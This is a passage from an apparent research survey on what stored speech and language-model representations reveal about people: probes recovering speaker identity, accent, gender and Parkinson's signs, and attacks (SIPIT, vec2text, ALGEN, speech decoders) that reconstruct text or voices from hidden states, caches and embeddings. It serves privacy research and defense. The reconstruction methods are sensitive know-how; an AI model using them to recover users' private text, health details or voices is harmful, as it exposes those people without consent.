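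Larger models don't fit the pattern. Chiu and colleagues found that in several of them, speaker accuracy falls at intermediate depths and then rises again, peaking at layer 19 of 24 in wav2vec 2.0-Large. The later layers probably make existing speaker information easier to use for a probe that receives only the average of the frames.

The best layer depends on the test, even for one of the smaller models, wav2vec 2.0-Base. Chiu and colleagues' probe did best at layer 3. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then rose toward the last ones. Their linear probe used one frame at a time and still reached 94.5% accuracy at the best layer, with each speaker weighted equally. A single frame at layer 0 depends on 25 milliseconds of sound, while a frame at a late layer can depend on the whole recording, which probably explains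 much of the rise. A probe that uses an average over frames draws on the whole recording at every layer.

Training a model to transcribe speech reduces speaker information in its upper layers. Shen and colleagues found that speaker accuracy fell in the later layers of a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for this task, but stayed above the baseline in every layer.

How the information is encoded also changes with depth. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda trained decoders to reconstruct audio from one layer, then gave them frames from another. The speaker's voice carried over less reliably than the words between distant layers. An attacker with a stolen vector would therefore benefit from knowing which layer it came from.

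The clearest loss of speaker identity occurs in Gemma-4-12B, an open language model from Google that has no speech encoder. It takes in the waveform in 40-millisecond pieces and processes them in its 48 language model layers. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer using 4,620 recordings of people reading sentences. A linear probe identified the speaker 99.7% of the time at layer 6, 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at layer 48, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

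Gender, unlike speaker identity, was still predictable at the last layer, where the probe scored 0.998 out of 1, the same as at layer 8. About a quarter of the variation in pitch also remained predictable there. Storing only Gemma's last layer would have hidden the speaker's identity from this probe but still exposed their gender, which halves the number of candidates.

### Other languages, and separate directions for voice and words

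Most of this research uses English. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, compared wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, testing each on all four languages and Thai, with 40 speakers per language. Probes for speech sounds and tones did somewhat better when the training and test languages matched, but probes for speakers did not. Speaker accuracy was generally highest around layers 2 to 4, whatever the language. Probes can therefore identify speakers just as well when the model was trained on a different language.

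Training on transcripts doesn't remove age or gender information from a speech encoder. *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech* (Aldabergen, Kynabay and Kadyrov, 2026) examined a version of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, fine-tuned for Kazakh. It found strong age and gender information at every layer, with little change by depth. Information about speaker identity varied only weakly between layers, and emotion was easiest to predict from the middle layers.

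Gubian and colleagues also measured how much the information about speakers and speech sounds overlaps in the 768 numbers in each frame. They averaged all the vectors from each speaker and found the directions in which these 40 averages differed most, then did the same for the speech sounds. Finally, they deleted the speaker directions and measured what share of the variation between speech sounds remained. A share of 1 means that the two sets of directions are at right angles, so deleting one leaves the other intact.

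The share was high for every combination of training and test language, so speakers and speech sounds occupy largely orthogonal subspaces, at least in wav2vec 2.0. Tones overlapped with speakers slightly more, perhaps because both affect pitch. Gubian and colleagues think that models separate properties that vary independently in speech. In support of this, tones and speech sounds overlapped most in Thai, where certain tones tend to occur with certain sounds, and least in Mandarin, where they vary more independently.

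This separation helps an attacker, who can ignore the words and concentrate on the voice. It also suggests a defense: delete the speaker directions and keep the rest. But the method works with averages, so it misses combinations of speaker and sound, such as one person's unusual way of saying a particular vowel. An accent consists largely of such combinations, so it could survive the deletion.

### Accent and health

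Probes seem to predict accents more easily when the accents are more distinct. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* by Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026) covers 24 speech encoders and more than 50,000 recordings, many by non-native speakers of English. In Whisper-large-v3, accent was easiest to predict about 71% of the way through the encoder, near layer 23 of 32. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) independently found almost the same location, with an average accuracy of 97.0% at layer 22.

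The layer where a trait is easiest to recover differs between model designs. Accent peaked at 57% of the depth on average in the 17 Transformers that Roll and colleagues tested, and at 35% in the seven Conformers, which add convolutions to each layer. Gender peaked earlier in both, at 28% and 16% respectively. The difference between designs was statistically robust for accent but less so for gender. An auditor who checks the same layer in every model could therefore miss the layer where accent is most exposed.

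American regional accents were much harder to predict. Rahul and colleagues tried to distinguish eight dialect regions using Gemma's representations and scored at most 0.25 out of 1, compared with 0.035 for always naming the most common region. The regions were broad and each recording was a single sentence read aloud, so longer and more casual speech might reveal more.

Signs of illness also survive in speech encoders. In *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment* (2025), Yue, Kayande and colleagues probed the encoder of Whisper-Medium for the presence and severity of dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. The most informative layers were around 13 to 15, according to *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026). Fine-tuning the model to transcribe dysarthric speech changed this pattern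 only modestly.

Giri, Pang and Kawahara (2026), in *Exploiting Speech LLM Representations for Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Detection*, used probes to detect Parkinson's disease from Czech, German and Spanish speech. Speakers held vowels, repeated syllables quickly and read aloud, and no speaker appeared in both the training and test sets. Results are given as AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random recording from a person with Parkinson's higher than one from a healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best encoder layer of Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech, reached 0.911 with training data from all three languages, and 0.828 on Spanish after training only on German and Czech.

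The researchers picked those layers by their results on the test data, which an attacker couldn't do. When they chose the layer in advance, using only the training languages, the AUC for Spanish fell to 0.702. A small network that learned how much weight to give each layer brought it back up to 0.850. An attacker who steals all the layers may therefore learn more about a person's health than one who has to choose a single layer in advance.

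### From the encoder to the language model

Many voice assistants now connect a speech encoder to a language model. A projector converts the encoder's frames into vectors the language model can process, and the language model's layers, often called the decoder, produce the answer. A service could store representations from any of these stages. In *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, Sepanta and Brutti (2026) tested how well a classifier could infer demographic and emotional attributes from the representations at each stage. They found that leakage depends on both the stage and the attribute.

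Parkinson's disease is usually easier to detect from the encoder than from the decoder. In the test with all three languages, Giri and colleagues found that the best AUC fell from 0.887 in Ultravox's encoder to 0.739 in its decoder, but only from 0.887 to 0.874 in Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni also generates speech, which may be why it preserves details of the voice.

Speaking style survives in some decoders. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify style from recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including whispering and laughing. They tested each probe on a speaker it had not trained on. Accuracy peaked at 82% to 85% late in the encoder, compared with 14% for guessing. It stayed at 78% to 80% throughout Qwen2-Audio's decoder and fell to 74% by the end of Qwen2.5-Omni's. In Chroma-4B's decoder, it dropped to 58%, recovered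 to 80% and ended at about 60%.

How much of a speaker's identity reaches the language model depends heavily on the front end. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied Moshi and SALM-Duplex, two models that can listen and talk at the same time. They trained a speaker-verification network on the models' hidden states and measured its equal error rate (EER). A lower EER means that more of the speaker's identity leaks.

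| Model | What its front end learned to do | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Reproduce sound | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| SALM-Duplex, modified | Reproduce sound | 7.5% | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| SALM-Duplex | Transcribe speech | 24.6% | 28.6% | 32.1% |

Even the best of these figures, 32.1%, is well below the 50% an attacker would get by guessing. Without protection, the speaker also became much easier to link across recordings within the first few turns of a conversation.

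Kuzmin and colleagues recovered speaker identity almost completely from Moshi's last layer, while Rahul and colleagues recovered almost none from Gemma's. The gap may come partly from the models, since Moshi was trained to predict audio as well as text, and partly from the attacks. Kuzmin and colleagues trained a full speaker-recognition network on the sequence of frames, whereas Rahul and colleagues trained a linear probe on the average of the frames, with only about eight recordings per speaker. The stronger attack might recover more from Gemma's last layer.

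Models can also lose gender information partway through. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) examined systems that use an adapter to feed speech into a text translation model. Before the adapter, gender probes scored 89.6% on average in one system and 68.5% in another. The adapters then removed much of the remaining gender information. In a conventional speech translation model without an adapter, gender remained easy to predict.

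A model's answers don't reliably show what information its layers contain. When Giri and colleagues asked the models directly whether a speaker had Parkinson's, their answers were about as accurate as guessing. Jo, Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026), when they attached several audio encoders to the language model Qwen3.5-4B. On one set of acted emotions, a probe on the Whisper-Small encoder was right 59% of the time, while the full model's multiple-choice answers were right 28% of the time.

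They then retrained only the output weights for the answer letters, about 10,000 to 26,000 numbers per task. Average accuracy across six tasks covering speech and other sounds rose by 30 to 42 percentage points, depending on the encoder. The information had reached the last layer, but the original output weights had made little use of it.

Jo and colleagues also compared distances between vectors at the language model's output. For the three encoders whose figures they discuss, vectors from two speakers saying the same sentence were, on average, 88% to 90% as far apart as vectors from one speaker saying two different sentences.

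### What a probe's score can and cannot show

Researchers use control tasks to check that a high score doesn't come mainly from the probe's own learning. In these tasks, the probe has to learn labels that carry no information. Rahul and colleagues shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probe at every layer. Most of the shuffled probes did no better than guessing, so the real scores did not come from the training procedure alone.

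Shuffling the labels can't rule out misleading cues, however. If every speaker in a dataset used a different microphone, a probe could identify speakers by their microphones. Shuffling would break that link too, so the probe's accuracy would drop just as it would if the probe relied on voices. The risk is realistic, because *Beyond Transcription* found that a probe on Whisper's encoder could distinguish noisy recordings from clean ones with 90% accuracy.

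Identity probes usually work with a closed set of speakers. Chiu and colleagues trained their probe on an average of 160 recordings from each of 1,327 speakers, and it can identify only those speakers. Its 99.5% accuracy shows that their voices are easy to tell apart, but not that a stranger could be recognized from one earlier recording. Kuzmin and colleagues came closer to measuring that risk by training their attacker on one group of people and testing it on another.

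How researchers split the data also matters for the other attributes. Chiu and colleagues divided their training and validation data by recording, so the same people appear in both, and a probe that recognizes a voice can repeat the label it learned for that person. This is probably harmless for gender, since Rahul and colleagues reached 0.998 with speakers that were new to the probe. But it could ruin a health experiment with 50 patients and 50 healthy volunteers, because a probe could classify everyone correctly just by recognizing their voices. Giri and colleagues split their data by speaker for this reason.

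Attributes also overlap. Men's voices are lower on average than women's, so a probe for gender may rely mostly on pitch. That doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants the right answer, but if a developer tries to delete gender and leaves pitch alone, gender may still be easy to infer.

Shen and colleagues address this overlap with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction. Instead of predicting the speaker from a hidden state, it predicts the hidden state from a list of features, including the speaker's identity, the speech sounds and acoustic measurements such as pitch. The researchers measure the share of the variation that the prediction leaves unexplained, then remove one feature and measure again:

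contribution of the speaker = unexplained share without the speaker − unexplained share with all features

In the original wav2vec 2.0-Base and in the version fine-tuned for transcription, speaker identity contributed less than either speech sounds or acoustic measurements, even though an ordinary probe could identify the speakers. In a third version, fine-tuned to identify speakers, identity accounted for almost everything in the top layers.

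The encoding probe is useful for understanding a model, but a small contribution from speaker identity doesn't mean that speakers are safe from identification. The few bits that identify a speaker can fit into a tiny part of the variation. The method also attributes to speaker identity only what the other features can't explain, and those features include pitch and vocal tract resonances, which help make a voice recognizable.

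Low scores call for even more caution than high ones. Koduru and colleagues compared Whisper's representations of the same sentence in different speaking styles, using a standard similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The similarity was between 0.92 and 1.00 at every layer, which seemed to suggest that the encoder ignored style. Yet the accuracy of a linear probe for style rose from 51% at the first layer to 83% at the last. Probes can also miss information, so Kuzmin and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on leakage.

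## Probing language model hidden states for facts about the author

The sentence "My mum drives me to dialysis on Tuesdays" contains clues to the writer's nationality and age without stating either. "Mum" suggests someone from Britain, Ireland or Australia, and a person whose mother drives them to appointments is probably not elderly. Hidden states can retain such clues simply because they retain the words, topic and style. A language model may also combine the clues into an inference about the writer, since that can help it predict the next word. When a probe recovers the writer's age, it is hard to tell whether it is using the clues or the model's inference. This matters to researchers who want to know whether a model forms a picture of its user, but not to an attacker who only wants the writer's age.

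### Authorship in sentence embeddings

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) tested whether a sentence's embedding reveals who wrote it. They took sentences from a collection of 14,000 books and gave the attacker embeddings of 10 to 50 sentences by each author. The attacker then used a linear classifier to identify who wrote each new sentence, from 100 to 800 candidates. A prediction counted as correct if the right author was among the classifier's top five choices.

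For comparison, they trained a small neural network on the same few sentences as raw text. It did worse than the embedding-based classifiers in every setting. This is consistent with the rule that no layer adds information, because the best embedding models had already learned from 40 million other sentences. Their vectors made clues usable that the small network had too few examples to find.

Those models had learned to give similar vectors to sentences that appear near each other in a book. Neighboring sentences usually share an author, so this objective favors information about authorship as a side effect. Sentences in a novel also share characters and settings, and Song and Raghunathan do not describe splitting their data by book. Their classifier may therefore have recognized some books instead of their authors' styles.

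In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) probed general pretrained language models for gender and age, attributes that many writers share. They measured description length as well as accuracy. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. It is short when a probe learns the attribute from few examples, so it helps distinguish information that is easy to extract from information that takes a lot of training to find.

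### A chatbot's picture of its user

In 2024, Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot had apparently inferred about them and let them change it. It used linear probes to predict four user attributes from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Real conversations with reliable labels were scarce, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with assigned attributes. "Reading" probes used the hidden state after an added prompt about the user. "Control" probes, meant for steering the model, used the state at the end of the user's message.

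The probes were very accurate, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a much simpler classifier does about as well. It uses no language model and was trained on the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common group | Word and letter frequencies | Reading probe | Control probe |
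|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 | 95 |

Garg calls the score available from simple features the floor and the best possible score the ceiling. The probe's result can then be expressed as a share of the gap between them:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap for age is only about two percentage points, too small for a probe to show much. The role-played users made their attributes obvious in what they wrote. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Part of the signal also came from the style of the model playing the user. When the frequency classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

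Hidden states are no safer to store when the attribute is easy to predict from the text alone. Someone who steals the states without the text can still recover the attribute, whether the model inferred it or only preserved the words that reveal it.

### Stereotypes and real conversations

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) distinguished stated facts from suggestive topics in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained probes on introductions that either stated the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gave none of these details. Before taking each hidden state, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is". Probe accuracy reached 100% in the first half of the layers in all three models, which is unsurprising when the introduction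 contains the answer.

They then tested conversations in which users never stated the attribute but talked about stereotyped foods, hobbies or character traits. The probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" in up to 98.8% of conversations about topics stereotypically linked to Asian people, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero with neutral topics to 24.6% with stereotyped ones. Even when users stated their gender, the probe on Llama predicted the wrong one up to 38.6% of the time if they discussed interests associated with another gender.

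These probes recover what the model assumes about the author, which may be false. For example, the model may assume that someone who often eats miso soup is Asian when they aren't. An attacker who trusts the probe may learn little about the author's race, but a false label can also harm the author.

Real conversations give much weaker results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. One has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 from 1,220 people in India and the United States. They probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B at the last token. No person appeared in both the training and test sets.

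The probes generally beat both random guessing and always naming the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. Their best macro-F1 scores were about 40 out of 100 with all groups included and about 70 with two equally common groups. Macro-F1 weights every group equally and falls when a probe misses members of a group or wrongly assigns others to it. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

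Even these modest scores may partly reflect topic. In the first collection, younger people talked more about job searches and older people more about climate change, so a probe for age could do better than chance by recognizing the topic. In the second collection, about three-quarters of the conversations began with a prompt supplied by the organizers, which made topic a much weaker clue. The results also cover only one conversation at a time, while a service that stores a person's chats for years would give an attacker many more clues to combine.

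*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that probes trained on artificial text can transfer badly to natural text. Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes had a macro-F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations reached 0.70 to 0.72.

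However, Holmov and colleagues took their labels from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and had no information about who the users really were. A score of 0.70 therefore measures how well a probe predicts the model's guess, which may be wrong.

### How the depth pattern differs from speech

In real text conversations, probes did better than simple guessing mainly in later layers. In speech encoders, probes can predict gender from any layer, and pitch is easiest to predict near the start. Accent is closer to the text result, since probes predicted it best about 71% of the way through Whisper's encoder.

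Some of this contrast probably comes from how researchers measure. Speech probes usually average all the frames, while the text probes use only the last token, whose starting vector contains nothing about the earlier words. Attention has to carry that information to the last token over several layers. If researchers averaged all the tokens, even the starting vectors would preserve much of the information about which words occur, and Garg's results show how much words alone can reveal. An early layer that looks safe at the last token may therefore leak a good deal at other positions.

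### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A model may retain an attribute without using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state along the direction that a probe has found, which is called steering, and check whether the answers change. *What Kind of User Are You* (Chen et al., 2025) follows up the dashboard work by testing whether the user's attributes change the internal representation and whether changing that representation alters the answer. It reports a causal link, again in role-played conversations.

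In the 2025 experiments with stereotypes, Neplenbroek and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights for a chosen group to the hidden states. When they steered toward the identity a user had stated, the models rated that group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, despite the stereotyped topics. Steering toward "no information" generally failed, and the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when asked for stories or recommendations.

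Users can't reliably discover these assumptions by asking. After stereotyped conversations, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions such as "What is my race?" But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked Llama for a story about a festival from their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A forum post, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, similarly reports that Llama 3.2-3B's internal representation of the user's age changed within a turn or two when the user changed, but the model rarely acknowledged the change or acted on it.

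Holmov and colleagues designed their method for steering as well as reading. It compresses a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers into a user vector v of 128, then adds this vector to the state h′ of a second copy of the model:

v = Ah

new h′ = h′ + Bv

The second copy receives only a question about the user, not the conversation. The researchers train the matrices A and B until the copy's answers match those of the original model, so all its information about the user has to come through v. They can then change an attribute, for example from male to female, by adding the difference between the average vectors of the two groups.

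Such changes flipped 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the targeted attribute. Changes of the same size flipped 21% when computed from the raw hidden states and 13% when made in a random direction. The edits were not very precise, as they also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about the user, but ordinary behavior also changed. For example, altering the user's inferred intent changed whether a model refused the same harmful request.

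When a probe's direction fails to steer a model, the probe may be at fault. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested probes for the birth years of named people at layer 8 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. Earlier research had found a direction there that changes the model's answers, so a probe that couldn't steer the model must have missed it. Unregularized probes, which have no penalty for large weights, were prone to missing it. The people in this test were the subjects of the text, not its authors, but the same problem could affect author probes.

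A model can also still recognize an attribute after researchers reduce that attribute's influence on a particular kind of answer. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected features of Gemma-2-9B. This reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, but the model could still recognize demographics from names. Less stereotyped answers therefore don't show that the hidden states contain less personal information.

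*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced answers to individual neurons. Users shared a fact about themselves and asked for a Wikipedia-style infobox, which forced the model to fill in fields such as gender and religion. The researchers call this dataset "relatively contrived", and one neuron they list for the gender task responds to words related to "gender". That neuron helps the model identify which field to fill in but carries no information about the user.

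In real conversations, a model's inferences about a user's demographics seem to have little influence on its advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) added the same salary questions to different users' conversations and compared Gemma's recommendations. For two users from the same demographic group who had discussed the same topic, the recommendations differed by $1,494 on average. The average difference was $1,508 when only the group differed and $1,678 when only the topic did. Topic can still lead to unequal treatment of demographic groups, because they tend to discuss different things.

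### Recurrent state

Some newer models replace many of their attention layers with recurrent layers. Instead of adding to a key-value cache for every token, these layers combine all the tokens into a table of fixed size, called the recurrent state. In one common design, Gated DeltaNet, each token changes the state S as follows:

new S = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value. The factor α makes older information fade, and β controls how strongly the new token overwrites what the state held for similar keys. No entry belongs to a single token, so a service can't remove a fact by deleting the entry for the word that revealed it.

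*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tests how much a small part of a model's recurrent state reveals about the author of a text. Fu, Liu and colleagues ran comments by 300 synthetic authors through Qwen3.5-2B, which has 18 recurrent layers and six attention layers. The attacker saw 8,192 of the state's roughly 4.7 million numbers (0.174%), chosen without regard to the authors' attributes. They tested the attack only on authors it hadn't trained on.

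Its age estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age of the training authors. Nearly half of the estimates (47.7%) missed the true age by no more than five years, about twice the share that the median guess achieved (24.0%). It also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common group.

Language models wrote the comments to fit assigned profiles, so the clues to each profile may be more obvious than in real people's writing. Fu and colleagues also didn't compare the attack with a classifier based on word frequencies. Their results show that the hidden state leaks attributes of these authors, but not whether the model inferred the attributes or just retained words associated with them.

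A separate experiment tested whether information remains after a conversation moves on. Fu and colleagues planted a private fact with four possible values in conversations with 128 made-up people, then continued with public topics. After 24 more turns, a classifier trained before those turns still identified the fact 42.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% on matched conversations where the researchers had replaced the fact. Guessing would give 25%. Rules for how the assistant should respond also remained detectable, at 45.3% compared with 25.8%. They didn't test whether clues to age last as long.

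To test whether a language model uses its recurrent state, researchers paired versions of the same conversation that differed in an assigned response rule. Just before a new question, they replaced one version's recurrent state with the other's and left the attention cache unchanged. In all 384 pairs, the model's preference shifted toward the rule from the other version. The average shift multiplied the odds in favor of that rule by about six. Replacing the state in only the last six recurrent layers had nearly the same effect. The test used assigned rules, and it is still unknown whether the model uses an author's age in the same way.

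Fu and colleagues also used the hardware's power consumption to recover private facts and estimate ages, so an attacker may not need to read the stored numbers.

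## Reconstructing the input from stored representations

A probe can only find an attribute that someone thought to test for, but an attacker who reconstructs the input gets every attribute the sentence or recording contains. For example, an attacker who recovers "My mum drives me to dialysis on Tuesdays" learns about the person's illness, weekly routine and mother.

An attacker who has the model can check a reconstruction by running the recovered text through it and comparing the result with the stolen representation. A probe's guess about a person's age can't be checked this way. A failed reconstruction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Glytsos and McFee (2026) point out in *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* that failure may only reflect the limits of the decoder, the network that turns the representation back into an input.

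### One token at a time

SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on their injectivity proof, works because a hidden state in a decoder-only model depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "my", "mum" and "drives", and a user types "my mum". The attacker has a copy of the model and one layer's hidden states at both positions, each consisting of two numbers.

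| Position | Stored state | State if the token is "my" | If it is "mum" | If it is "drives" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2, after "my" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |

The attacker first runs the model on each token alone. Only "my" produces the stored state at position 1, so the prompt starts with "my". The attacker then tries "my my", "my mum" and "my drives", and only "my mum" produces the stored state at position 2.

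SIPIT needs at most as many tries as the number of tokens in the prompt multiplied by the size of the vocabulary. For ten tokens and Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000, that is about 1.28 million tries, while guessing whole prompts blindly could take around 10⁵¹. SIPIT also uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and on Llama it tested only about 270 candidates per token, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

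On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. A tenth of the prompts were random tokens, so the algorithm doesn't depend on the text making sense. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. This took about nine minutes per prompt on Llama.

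SIPIT requires the model itself and the states at every position in one layer. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked key-value cache as one possible source. The same matching should work on cached keys and values, since the attacker can also compute those for each candidate. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but for a closed one the attacker would have to be the provider or have access to the provider's systems.

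### A slower search that detects its own errors

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attack the last layer of GPT-2 small. For each position, they start with an arbitrary input vector and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's hidden state comes close to the stolen one. They then look up the real tokens nearest to the adjusted vector and test them one by one.

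With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, they recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token web prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but increasing only the adjustments to 2,000 had already raised the rate to about 84%, so both changes seem to have helped. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all 100 at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

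With the slower method, an attacker can tell which recovered prompts to trust without seeing the originals. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through the model and added up the mismatch between the resulting states and the stolen ones. By the end of a prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect reconstructions differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

The researchers don't give a separate recovery rate for names, but they report that proper nouns, technical terms and digits were recovered more reliably than common tokens. Most errors involved tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose starting vectors lie close to many others. If that pattern is right, exact-match rates understate the privacy risk, because a prompt recovered with a wrong "the" still reveals a person's illness. However, the evidence is largely error counts, and common words would produce the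 most errors even if all words were equally hard to recover.

### A whole text from one vector

Vector databases usually store one embedding per text, so an attacker has no sequence of states to match. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, an attack that works on a single embedding. One network turns the stolen embedding into a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds that guess with the model that produced the stolen embedding. A second network receives the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a better guess. The process repeats until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the stolen one.

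Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report that vec2text, in its strongest setting, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, they adapted the attack to newer commercial models. They tested 800 English texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. GTR-base is an older open model.

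| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health texts were requests to a chatbot, so their high rate doesn't show that medical records are especially exposed. Many of the requests may follow stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can partly guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack with shuffled or missing embeddings, so it is unclear how much of the reconstructed text came from the embeddings and how much from guessing.

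The rates aren't an upper limit either. The attack made at most five corrections per text, and more corrections or a wider search might recover more. The failures probably don't happen because the vector is too small to hold the text. At 32 bits per number, the 1,536 numbers in OpenAI's vector occupy 49,152 bits, while 80 characters of plain English text take up 640.

Inexact reconstructions of prose were usually close in meaning to the original. On a 100-point similarity scale, every type of prose averaged more than 87 for all three models. But a reconstruction can score high even with a wrong name or weekday, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names, numbers or illnesses were correct.

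Vec2text doesn't require the embedding model's weights, but the attacker must be able to send texts to the model and see the vectors. Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2text on about 8.8 million web passages, which took 32 to 62 hours on five graphics processors for each embedding model. An attacker can reuse the trained attack on any vector from the same model.

Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two of them:

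- ALGEN (2025) trains a text generator on public data with the attacker's own embedding model. It then learns a linear map from the victim's vectors to the attacker's, for which it needs only a small number of leaked vectors and the ability to query the victim's model.
- Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked examples and no training in advance. A language model proposes sentences, and the attack queries the victim's embedding model to work out which ones fit, adjusting its own linear map as it goes.

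All the reconstruction attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. Reconstruction is harder for a thief who has only the vectors, but keeping the model's name secret offers little protection because many companies use the same few commercial models, and a thief could try each one. ALGEN's use of a linear map also suggests that different models arrange texts in similar ways.

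### Bringing back a voice

An attacker reconstructing speech may recover only the words, only the voice, or both. Both can be recovered from the frame-by-frame hidden states of a self-supervised speech model. In *Kanade*, Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on WavLM's hidden states, averaged over layers 1, 2, 6 and 9. A speech recognizer got 2.0% of the words wrong in the rebuilt audio and 1.9% in the original recordings. Speaker similarity was 0.99 out of 1, but even the worst codec they tested scored 0.92, so the scale doesn't separate voices very sharply.

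A single layer can also be enough to rebuild speech. *Vec-Tok Speech* (2023) uses WavLM's layer 6, which its developers chose for its acoustic detail. Very late layers seem harder to use. *Neural Analysis and Synthesis* (2021) reports that in XLSR-53, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, vectors from the first layer clustered by speaker, while those from the last layer tended not to. The researchers couldn't train their speech generator on features from the last three layers.

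Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that decoders trained on late layers of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM worked fairly well on earlier layers, while decoders trained on early layers failed on late ones. An attacker who doesn't know which layer a stolen representation came from would therefore do better to train a decoder on a late layer.

Converting speech into phonetic tokens removes much more of the voice. *SpeechTokenizer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that speech rebuilt from clustered HuBERT layer 9 states had low speaker similarity when the decoder received no other information about the speaker. Speech rebuilt from the tokens of EnCodec, an audio codec, preserved both the words and the voice.

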